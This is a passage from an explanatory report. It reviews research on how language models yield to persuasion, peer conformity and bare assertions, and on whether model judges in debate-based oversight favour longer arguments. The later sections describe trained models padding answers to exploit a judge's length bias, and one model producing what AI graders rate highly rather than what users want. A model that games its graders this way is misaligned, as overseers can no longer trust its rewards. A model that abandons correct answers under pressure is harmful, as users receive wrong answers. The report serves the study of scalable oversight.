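A receiver may change its view more over several turns because it reads new arguments, because the persuader keeps pressing, or because it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, each extra turn can involve all three. For most persuaders, the first two messages had the largest effect, but this result is as hard to interpret as the early belief changes that Geng and colleagues found in long discussions.

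An experimenter could isolate the effect of new arguments by replacing the later messages with copies of the first, or with a bare request to reconsider. Presenting the same argument as a user's objection in one version and as a third party's text in another could isolate the model's tendency to agree with the user.

*Persuade Me if You Can* includes a partial check on whether the receiver was really persuaded. After the discussion, the researchers reminded the receiver of the original claim and asked for its opinion again. Agreement with false claims then fell, whichever model had been the persuader. Bozdag and colleagues attribute some of the earlier agreement to conversational pressure. They also found that the claim itself could change during the discussion. One receiver's score counted as successful persuasion even though it "completely supported" the statement that swallowed watermelon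 seeds grow in the stomach only as a humorous exaggeration for teaching children about nutrition.

In another test on the false claims, the receivers picked an answer from a list after the discussion. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, they both chose the persuader's false answer and reported agreement of 4 or 5. Much of the persuasion was therefore more than politeness, but this doesn't show which feature of the messages produced it.

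PersuasionBench instead tests how well models can judge and improve a tweet's popularity. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected about 1.6 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. The two tweets in a typical pair came from the same account within 45 days and had similar meanings, but one received many more likes. Models had to pick the more popular tweet, predict a tweet's popularity, or rewrite the less popular one. GPT-4o picked the right tweet 57% of the time, and 62% after seeing ten examples. A much smaller model the researchers trained on such data reached 81%.

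In PersuasionBench's main tasks, nobody tries to change a model's mind. Singh and colleagues matched the pairs of posts for account, date and meaning, but not for length, and likes measure appeal rather than argument quality. The benchmark therefore shows how well models understand what people like, but it can't show whether models themselves are swayed by the strength or the volume of arguments.

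### The same argument in two settings

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to separating an argument from the pressure around it. Eight models, including three sizes of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models, answered multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. Kim and Khashabi then selected questions on which another model had reached a different answer, and used that model's reasoning as the counter-argument. The original answer was right in about half of these cases, and the counter-argument supported the right answer in the rest.

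In one setting, the user gave the counter-argument as a follow-up to the model's answer. In the other, the model read the question, its own answer and the counter-argument in a single prompt and chose the more accurate response. The researchers also tried shorter follow-ups. The table shows how often the models adopted the other answer, averaged over all eight models.

| What the model read | All cases | Its own answer was right | Its own answer was wrong |
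|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning removed | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Follow-up with the answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The first two rows used the same full counter-argument, so neither its strength nor its length can explain the 12.5-point gap between them. The gap was largest in Llama-3.3-70B, which accepted 86% of the arguments when they came as follow-ups and 57% when they were presented side by side. GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse, at 38% and 46%, and in two other models the overall difference could be due to chance. A tendency to agree with users would explain the result, but the follow-up's position may also have mattered,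 because it was the last thing the model read.

Models that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 45% of cases after seeing detailed reasoning for it, and in 16% after seeing the answer alone. Removing the reasoning made the message both weaker and shorter, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of strength from that of length. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, meaningless padding alone produced much of the effect of visible reasoning.

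Kim and Khashabi also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the quality of both sides' reasoning in 319 cases, on a 25-point scale. When the tested model changed its answer, the counter-argument scored 0.9 points higher than the original on average. When it kept its answer, the original scored 2.6 points higher. This moderate relationship, about half a standard deviation, is consistent with models responding to quality. But the comparison doesn't hold length constant, and Gemini may give longer reasoning higher scores.

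Neither argument strength nor argument volume explains the last row of the table. "The answer should be C" is five words with no reasoning, yet it succeeded far more often than a full argument and over three times as often as the answer-only follow-up, which named the same option. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive tone. But the answer-only prompt also told the model to assess some "reasoning" and consider its own earlier analysis, while the bare assertion could pass for a correction from someone who had the answer key. Either way, a model that gives so much more weight to one phrasing of an unsupported answer is responding to something other than evidence.

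### Better and worse advocates

When two parties argue for opposite conclusions, the receiver cannot agree with both and has to compare their cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the real judges had disagreed, so neither outcome was clearly correct.

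Four models wrote arguments of at most 300 words for each side: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty judges (models with particular reasoning settings) then read the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. Each advocate argued for both parties at random. If arguments had no effect, each advocate would therefore win half the time against any other. The study's measure of persuadability is the distance from that result:

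persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 0.25. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

Low persuadability could mean that a judge had a firm view of the case, or that it couldn't tell which argument was better. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests, one that reversed the order of the parties and one that gave each judge a single GPT-5.1 argument against the decision it had reached without any arguments. The table shows results for five of the judges. The last two columns use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

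| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Reversed order changes the result | One-sided argument changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

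GPT-5-nano looked like the most independent judge in the two-sided test, but a one-sided argument usually persuaded it. Changing the order of the arguments changed its decision in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. It was hard to persuade in the two-sided test only because it couldn't distinguish between the two sides' arguments. Gemini was stable in every test.

Results in the one-sided test also depended on the setting. When the prompt included Claude Sonnet 4.5's earlier decision and the same argument appeared as a reply from the user, the share of changed decisions rose from 11% to 55%. The share rose for all four Claude configurations, by 31 to 59 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 became slightly harder to persuade. So the pressure that Kim and Khashabi found isn't common to all models.

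The study measures argument quality by which model is the advocate, so quality amounts to success with model judges. Ratings by two law graduates only partly support this measure. They compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest.

Another test gives some evidence that content mattered. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate compete against itself, with one version using a summary of the arguments from the real case. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin.

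Because of the word limit, an advocate who made more arguments had fewer words for each. The number of arguments had a small effect, whose direction depended on the judge. The four Qwen judges ruled for the side with more arguments 55% to 59% of the time, while the two Gemini 3 Pro judges did so 43% to 45% of the time. These figures are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the arguments, and two human annotators agreed on the count in only one of 50 texts.

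### Outnumbered by peers who argue

Adding people to one side of a discussion usually adds both arguments and votes. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*. They put each model's belief, rated from 1 to 5 for strength, in its prompt as a "belief box". The target model began with the correct answer to an exam question or the winning position from a human debate about professional ethics. Its opponents, all copies of the same model, argued for the other side over four rounds.

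Models did not reliably change their beliefs more often when they faced more opponents. On the exam questions, the share of receivers that changed their belief was lower with three opponents than with one in every model. It fell from 18.4% to 15.0% in Llama, from 18.0% to 15.4% in Phi-4 and from 3.2% to 0.6% in GPT-4o-mini, though the drop in Llama was not statistically significant. On the ethics cases, Phi-4's rate rose from 35% with one opponent to 47% with four, while Llama's fell from 15% to 8%. GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its belief on these cases.

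Bilgin and colleagues count their hypothesis about group size as supported, but the exam results contradict the idea that larger groups persuade more. This may be because a wrong answer to a factual question is hard to defend at length, so additional speakers expose its flaws. The opponents were also copies of one model and may have repeated each other.

### Peers who give no reasons

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer to a simple question, but did so less often when one member of the group dissented. Researchers now run similar tests on models by adding other agents' answers to the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) distinguishes conformity to these agents from deference to users, because the agents only agree with one another and never address the model being tested.

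*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they gave up correct answers more often as more peers asserted a wrong one. How emphatically any one peer asserted it mattered much less. When the whole group was wrong, models that abandoned an answer switched to the peers' option 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% of the time on the harder GPQA science questions, so confusion alone doesn't explain the changes.

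Models adopted the group's answer less often when one dissenter gave the correct answer. The rate fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and by 16 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The study attributes this drop to what the dissenter said rather than to the loss of unanimity.

Results are less consistent on whether disagreement among peers reduces conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that Bellina and colleagues (2026) found an even split among peers nearly eliminated conformity on visual tasks. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a single correct ally made most models conform more on multiple-choice questions. Larger models generally conform less but remain vulnerable on questions at the limit of their ability.

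A receiver should sometimes follow a majority that gives no reasons. Suppose a question has four options, and each peer is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. A peer is then 4.5 times as likely to say B when B is right (60%) as when A is right (13.3%). A receiver that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of A should still prefer A after one peer says B, at 2 to 1. After two independent peers say B, it should prefer B at about 2 to 1. If the second peer merely copied the first, the receiver should still prefer A.

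The same arithmetic explains why a dissenter's answer matters. Five independent peers who all say B multiply its odds against A by about 1,850. If one of them says A instead, the factor falls to 91, because that vote cancels one of the four for B. If the dissenter names a third option, the factor is 410. Even the increase in conformity when an ally was present could have a rational explanation. A reader who suspects that the members of a unanimous group copied their answer should count the group as one source, and a dissenter is some evidence that they answered separately.

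Conformity is therefore not an error in itself. The experimenter makes the majority wrong in these tests, but the receiver has no way to tell. Conforming is most clearly a mistake when the receiver has strong evidence for its own answer or has information that the peers share a source.

### The cost of never yielding

Many tests give high scores to models that don't change their answers. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a receiver's resistance as 1 minus the persuasion rate, and its persuaders always argue for a false answer. A model that ignored every message would score perfectly, and it would also have done so in Zhao and colleagues' test of a defensive prompt. But a user would be unable to correct that model's mistakes.

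In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues expose models to misleading persuasion and valid corrections on knowledge and safety questions. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 27%.

Kim and Khashabi calculate a correction rate, the share of wrong answers that a model corrects minus the share of right answers that it abandons. The rate was highest for the side-by-side comparison, at 24.6 points. It was 21.1 for the follow-up with full reasoning, 17.1 for the bare assertion and 15.2 for the answer-only follow-up.

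A single difference can hide a loss of accuracy, however, because the effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it starts with half its answers right, the full-reasoning follow-ups raise its accuracy from 50% to about 61%. If it starts with 90% right and is challenged on every question, yielding at the same rates lowers its accuracy to 56%, because it gains about 7 points by correcting wrong answers but loses about 41 by giving up right ones. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 60%.

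The bare assertion has a slightly better correction rate than the answer-only follow-up, but it would lower this model's accuracy far more, from 90% to 31% rather than to 78%. Researchers should therefore report how often models correct wrong answers separately from how often they abandon correct ones.

Making a model more or less willing to yield doesn't improve its judgment. When Bilgin and colleagues instructed models to be more open-minded, the models changed their beliefs more often, whether the opposing argument had won or lost the original human debate. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* describes a similar trade-off for remedies against group pressure, in which models that better resist peers who are wrong become less open to peers who are right.

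## Do model judges in debates choose the better case or the longer one?

In a 2024 study, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments when it judged debates, but those arguments may also have contained more evidence. Later experiments limited both sides to the same length, which is fairer but doesn't measure the judge's preference for length. They suggest that debate does most to help judges reach the right answer when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In an October 2026 study, people became more accurate after reading debates and most model judges did not, although much of that difference comes from how often each group was right beforehand.

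### Why debate might favour the stronger case

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then reads the transcript and picks an answer. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's argument until the round is over, while in a sequential debate the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying.

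Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 50% of the time.

A consultant can leave out facts that hurt its case, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to supply them and point out errors. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the lack of a rebuttal is evidence that a claim is true. Suppose an opponent would refute a false claim 80% of the time and appear to refute a true one 10% of the time. A claim that survives then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in favor of being true. If the opponent caught only 20% of false claims, the ratio would be 0.9/0.8, or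 about 1.1, and survival would be almost no evidence of truth.

The judge also has to tell a sound rebuttal from one that is merely confident or long.

### The hidden-text experiment

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked a quote as verified if it matched the text. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts, and a preference model picked the most persuasive.

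| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the text. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In a debate, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

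Much of this success depended on the quotes. The model judge was most accurate when debaters could use only quotes, less accurate when they could add their own arguments, and least accurate when they had no quotes. The debaters' own arguments therefore helped the side that was wrong. The judge also needed detailed instructions before verification affected its decisions. With an early prompt, relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified didn't change the judge's accuracy. With a stricter prompt, the judge became less likely to choose whichever side had the unverified quotes.

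Longer debates didn't help the model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was no more accurate after six rounds than after one or two, and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round. Both sides wrote more in the longer debates, so this result doesn't show whether the judges prefer the side that writes more.

### How length can pass for strength

When Khan and colleagues had a critic suggest improvements to the debaters' arguments, the revised arguments won more often but were also much longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, rose with the word count.

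The paper concludes that model judges favour longer arguments, "even lower quality and less persuasive arguments". The tournament supports only part of that conclusion, because it had no separate measure of quality, and a 300-word argument has room for more quotes and replies to objections. The padding test by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of a pure length effect.

Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments in their main experiments. They asked debaters for 100 words, generated three candidates for each argument, and rejected any with fewer than 70 words or more than 150. If too few candidates remained, they shortened the ones that were too long. Consultants had a target of 200 words and a limit of 300. The judge therefore read at most 900 words in either protocol, so debate couldn't beat consultancy just by giving the judge more text.

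These limits reduce differences in length but don't remove them, since a 150-word argument is still more than twice as long as a 70-word one. Some evidence suggests that length didn't decide the results within this range. Debaters whose arguments had gone through a critic tended to write more than debaters whose arguments were the best of several drafts, but were less persuasive.

Without a control for length, neither high nor low accuracy shows whether a judge favors longer arguments. A judge that always picks the longer argument will be right 70% of the time if the debater with the right answer writes more in 70% of debates, perhaps because it has more evidence to cite. The same judge will be right 50% of the time if length is unrelated to which debater is right.

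Three measures need separating here:

- Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. Khan and colleagues calculate it from debates between copies of one model, so that neither side has the more skilful debater.
- A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Each debater argues both sides of every question, so the rate reflects persuasiveness rather than truth.
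- Length sensitivity is the change in win rate when one side's argument becomes longer but no better.

If a judge always chose the longer case, a wordy debater would have a 100% win rate against a terse one, but the judge's accuracy would be only 50% because the wordy debater defends the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues report both accuracy and win rates, but their tournament is an imperfect test of length sensitivity because the quality of the arguments could change along with their length.

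Human judges also read arguments of different lengths, 80 to 110 words in one condition and 300 to 350 in another. Their accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches of questions, which suggests that longer debates didn't make people much more or less accurate. Both debaters had the same limit, so this doesn't show whether people favour the longer side.

### Debate without a hidden text

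In the hidden-text experiment, the judge had to rely on the debaters. Khan and colleagues found little benefit from debate when judges had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, and on nine of them it was less accurate with debate than without it. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help the weaker Claude 2 either.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied weaker models as judges of stronger ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently do better than simply asking the judge. Debate could also lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

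Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They used human judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs, and gave some model judges personas to match. According to Carro and colleagues, debate again led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, and models with personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas. Debate thus remained useful despite people's beliefs, but the models' knowledge of these well-known subjects may account for much of their accuracy.

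### Comparing judges with a formal scoring rule

A good judge has to keep track of which arguments support or rebut which others. In Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, this ability is measured against Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD, a rule that scores arguments by their place in a network. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5. Attackers lower it and supporters raise it:

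attacked score = 0.5 × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

supported score = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × …

The a values are the attackers' final scores and the b values are the supporters'. An argument with both attackers and supporters gets the average of the two results, and one with neither keeps its score of 0.5. One of the test debates is about random breath tests for drivers.

| Argument | Attacked by | Supported by | Score |
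|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving | 3 | 2, 5, 7 | 0.49 |
| 2. A review found that they deter | none | none | 0.50 |
| 3. Many countries have seen no real fall | none | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4. A survey found no deterrent effect | none | none | 0.50 |
| 5. Checkpoints reduce crashes | 6 | none | 0.25 |
| 6. Repeat offenders ignore deterrents | none | none | 0.50 |
| 7. Random tests beat the alternatives | 8 | none | 0.25 |
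| 8. Police catch most offenders in other ways | none | none | 0.50 |

The attacked score of argument 1 is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. Its supported score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.859. The average of the two is 0.49, slightly below where argument 1 started. Although it has three supporters and only one attacker, two of the supporters are weak and the attacker is strong.

But QuAD is also biased towards volume. One unopposed supporter raises an argument's score to 0.75 and three raise it to 0.94, even if the three are rewordings of one point. Every argument also starts with the same score whatever its content, so a scientific review counts no more than an anecdote. A judge that discounted repeats and weighed evidence properly would sometimes disagree with QuAD. Agreement with QuAD therefore shows that a model follows the structure of a debate, but not that it measures argument strength.

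Sanayei and colleagues showed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B the arguments in order, without the links between them, and asked the models to rank them from strongest to weakest. In 19 short online debates, the average rank correlation with QuAD was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. On the much longer jury debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.35.

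The researchers then reordered the arguments while keeping the links between them the same. With the worked examples, Llama's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Llama's rankings therefore depended partly on the order of the arguments, which doesn't affect QuAD scores.

They also calculated the correlation separately for arguments of different lengths and at different points in the online debates.

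| Arguments grouped by | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first, plain instruction | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Length, shortest first, worked examples | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Position, earliest first, plain instruction | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Position, earliest first, worked examples | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

With the plain instruction, the models agreed with QuAD most about the shortest arguments. Worked examples removed most of the variation with length but not the variation with position. A model could get the same low correlation by ranking long arguments too high or too low, so the first pattern, which Sanayei and colleagues call a length bias, doesn't show a preference for longer arguments. The study doesn't measure length sensitivity, judge accuracy or win rates. The correlations are also rough because an average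 online debate has only about three arguments in each quarter.

### Debaters who argue against their own belief

Irving and colleagues' premise is about lying, but a debater that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore compared debaters arguing for and against their own views. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

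All four debaters did better in debates, as measured by Elo rating, when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model without knowing its belief, it rated the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and examples.

The judge's own opinions may explain this. In simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times with different debaters and argument orders, and on average it chose the same side 84.5% of the time. Language models learn from similar text and often share opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for what the judge already thought. Length may explain the higher ratings from GPT-5. Carro and colleagues cite research in which people's lies tended to be longer and more elaborate. The same may have been true of these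 models, although the debaters had a target of about 200 words per turn.

In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker has an extra chance to rebut and has the last word, so this advantage could come from better arguments or from the speaking order. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the study reports win rates and Elo ratings but not judge accuracy.

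### The October 2026 comparison of people and models

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues measured whether judges correct their own mistakes. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, with ten pairs of statements on each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one, similar in length and detail. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one paired with it is that the country only supported research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

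Each judge first stated a belief about a general question, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between two specific statements. It then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers ran five human experiments with 507 participants and more than 40 experiments with models. The main human comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

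Among the 92, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after, but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These figures somewhat overstate how much debate helped. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final accuracy wasn't clearly above that level. The 9-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance. Another 232 people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, 58 switched to the true statement and 25 switched away, which raised accuracy from 48% to 59%. Debate therefore helped people, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

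The larger models started from a very different position. The table shows their results when they were given no instruction about what to believe. The last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, separate corrected mistakes from lost right answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the group of 92) | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
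| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. But three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and all five abandoned a smaller share of their right answers, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Each model had only 14 to 30 mistakes to correct, so the correction rates are uncertain. The paper's title overstates its results. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates as the 92 people would have fallen to 81%. People who knew the subjects that well would probably have abandoned fewer right answers, but most of the contrast in overall accuracy comes from the different starting points.

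### What else could explain the difference

Carro and colleagues tried to give models the same starting point as people by putting a true or false general belief in the system prompt. For people, the table uses the general belief they already held.

| Judge | True general belief, before and after | False general belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People (the group of 92) | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
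| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly across both beliefs, by 7 and 10 points respectively. Debate made GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to choose the statement that fitted the assigned belief, whether it was true or false.

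However, an assigned belief differs from a real one. The prompt told models to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and these instructions can conflict. The debaters also had to argue from the matching general belief, so each debate made it clearer which statement fitted the role. A model playing its role faithfully would then move towards the assigned belief, even if it recognised the better case. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, which is consistent with this explanation.

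For the small open models, the order of the arguments mattered more than their content. When the models had no assigned belief, debate lowered accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, though only Gemma's fall from 72% to 48% was significant. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when the same argument came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Most of the decline came from debates in which the false side appeared first, so these models judged poorly mainly because they favoured the first argument. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

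The gap in ability between judge and debater may matter too. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models could learn little from a debate, while most of the people had no such knowledge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models too far below it. This explanation doesn't fully fit the people, who presumably knew the least and still benefited. The study also didn't vary ability in isolation, and people and models differ in many other ways. For instance, Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly.

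Adding more judges didn't make the models more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. Minority judges gave up true answers somewhat more often than false ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. This may be because different models make fewer of the same mistakes, although the personas could also have contributed.

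Length probably doesn't explain the contrast between people and models, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate with the same limit of 100 words per turn. But the study didn't vary length, so it can't show whether any of these judges, human or model, would have preferred a longer argument to a better one.

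## What does this mean for oversight that relies on model judges?

A judge that slightly prefers longer answers makes few mistakes in an ordinary test. It can do much more harm when another model is trained to maximize its scores, because adding words is easier than improving an answer. Debate may limit this problem, since an opponent can point out padding, but the theoretical guarantees for debate assume a more reliable judge than any model tested so far.

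### Where volume could enter

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. Several proposed solutions rely on a model judge, and a judge swayed by argument volume would make a different error in each.

| Scheme | Where volume could enter | Likely error |
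|---|---|---|
| A judge scores answers to provide training rewards | Longer answers get higher scores | The trained model learns to pad |
| Two models debate and a judge picks the winner | One side makes more points than the other can answer | The judge picks the side with more text |
| A critic lists the faults in a piece of work | Many small objections outweigh one serious fault | The judge rejects sound work or misses the serious fault |
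| A panel of judges votes or discusses | Several judges repeat the same mistake | The panel is too sure of a wrong verdict |
| A judge chooses between research proposals | A more elaborate plan looks more rigorous | Effort goes to the less valuable project |

### How a small bias grows in training

Suppose a judge scores each answer by its true quality, from 0 to 10, plus 0.1 for every 100 words. If one answer is 100 words longer than another, the bias changes the verdict only when their quality differs by less than 0.1. A developer who tested this judge on ordinary pairs of answers would find almost no errors.

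The developer then uses the judge to train a model whose 200-word answers have a quality of 6 and a score of 6.2. Training improves the answers until their quality reaches 7, the best this model can do, but their length can keep growing. Suppose each extra 100 words of padding lowers quality by 0.05 points because readers have to search for the content. The padding still raises the score by a net 0.05, so training keeps adding it. At 2,000 words, quality has fallen to 6.1 and the score has risen to 8.1. Since training began, the model has gained 1.9 points of reward but only 0.1 points of quality, although the judge's bias never changed.

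Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model trained on preferences to score answers. In their experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones trained to imitate it supplied the rewards. When they selected the best of many answers according to a small model, the large model's score followed this curve:

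true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how strongly the small model's errors lower the true score. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps rising. The formula covers errors of every kind, not just a preference for length.

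In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that across three training settings based on human preferences, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training. Models standing in for human raters measured that improvement, so they may have shared the bias toward length. The researchers also tried many ways to stop answers from growing longer, and traced most of the problem to the reward models, which had learned the bias from their preference data.

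A length penalty can correct this bias only if it is the right size. In the example above, subtracting 0.1 points per 100 words would cancel the bias exactly. Subtracting 0.2 would teach the model to leave out any 100-word passage that improved the answer by less than 0.1 points, even if it contained useful evidence. A real judge's bias varies from question to question, so no single penalty is right for all of them.

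Length penalties can still help. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added one to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. The penalty prevented the models from exploiting length and raised win rates by up to 20% in comparisons that controlled for length.

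Models may also be trained on their own judgments. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) cites an observation by Wu et al. (2024) that some biases may intensify over repeated rounds of training. The hints of similar behaviour in recent models are only impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That doesn't show that a judge's preference for length was the cause.

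The bias has also changed direction. The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down. This bias can grow in the same way as a bias towards length. Training against such a judge would push a model towards short answers, and the model might drop evidence that a reader needs.

### Does debate training show the same drift?

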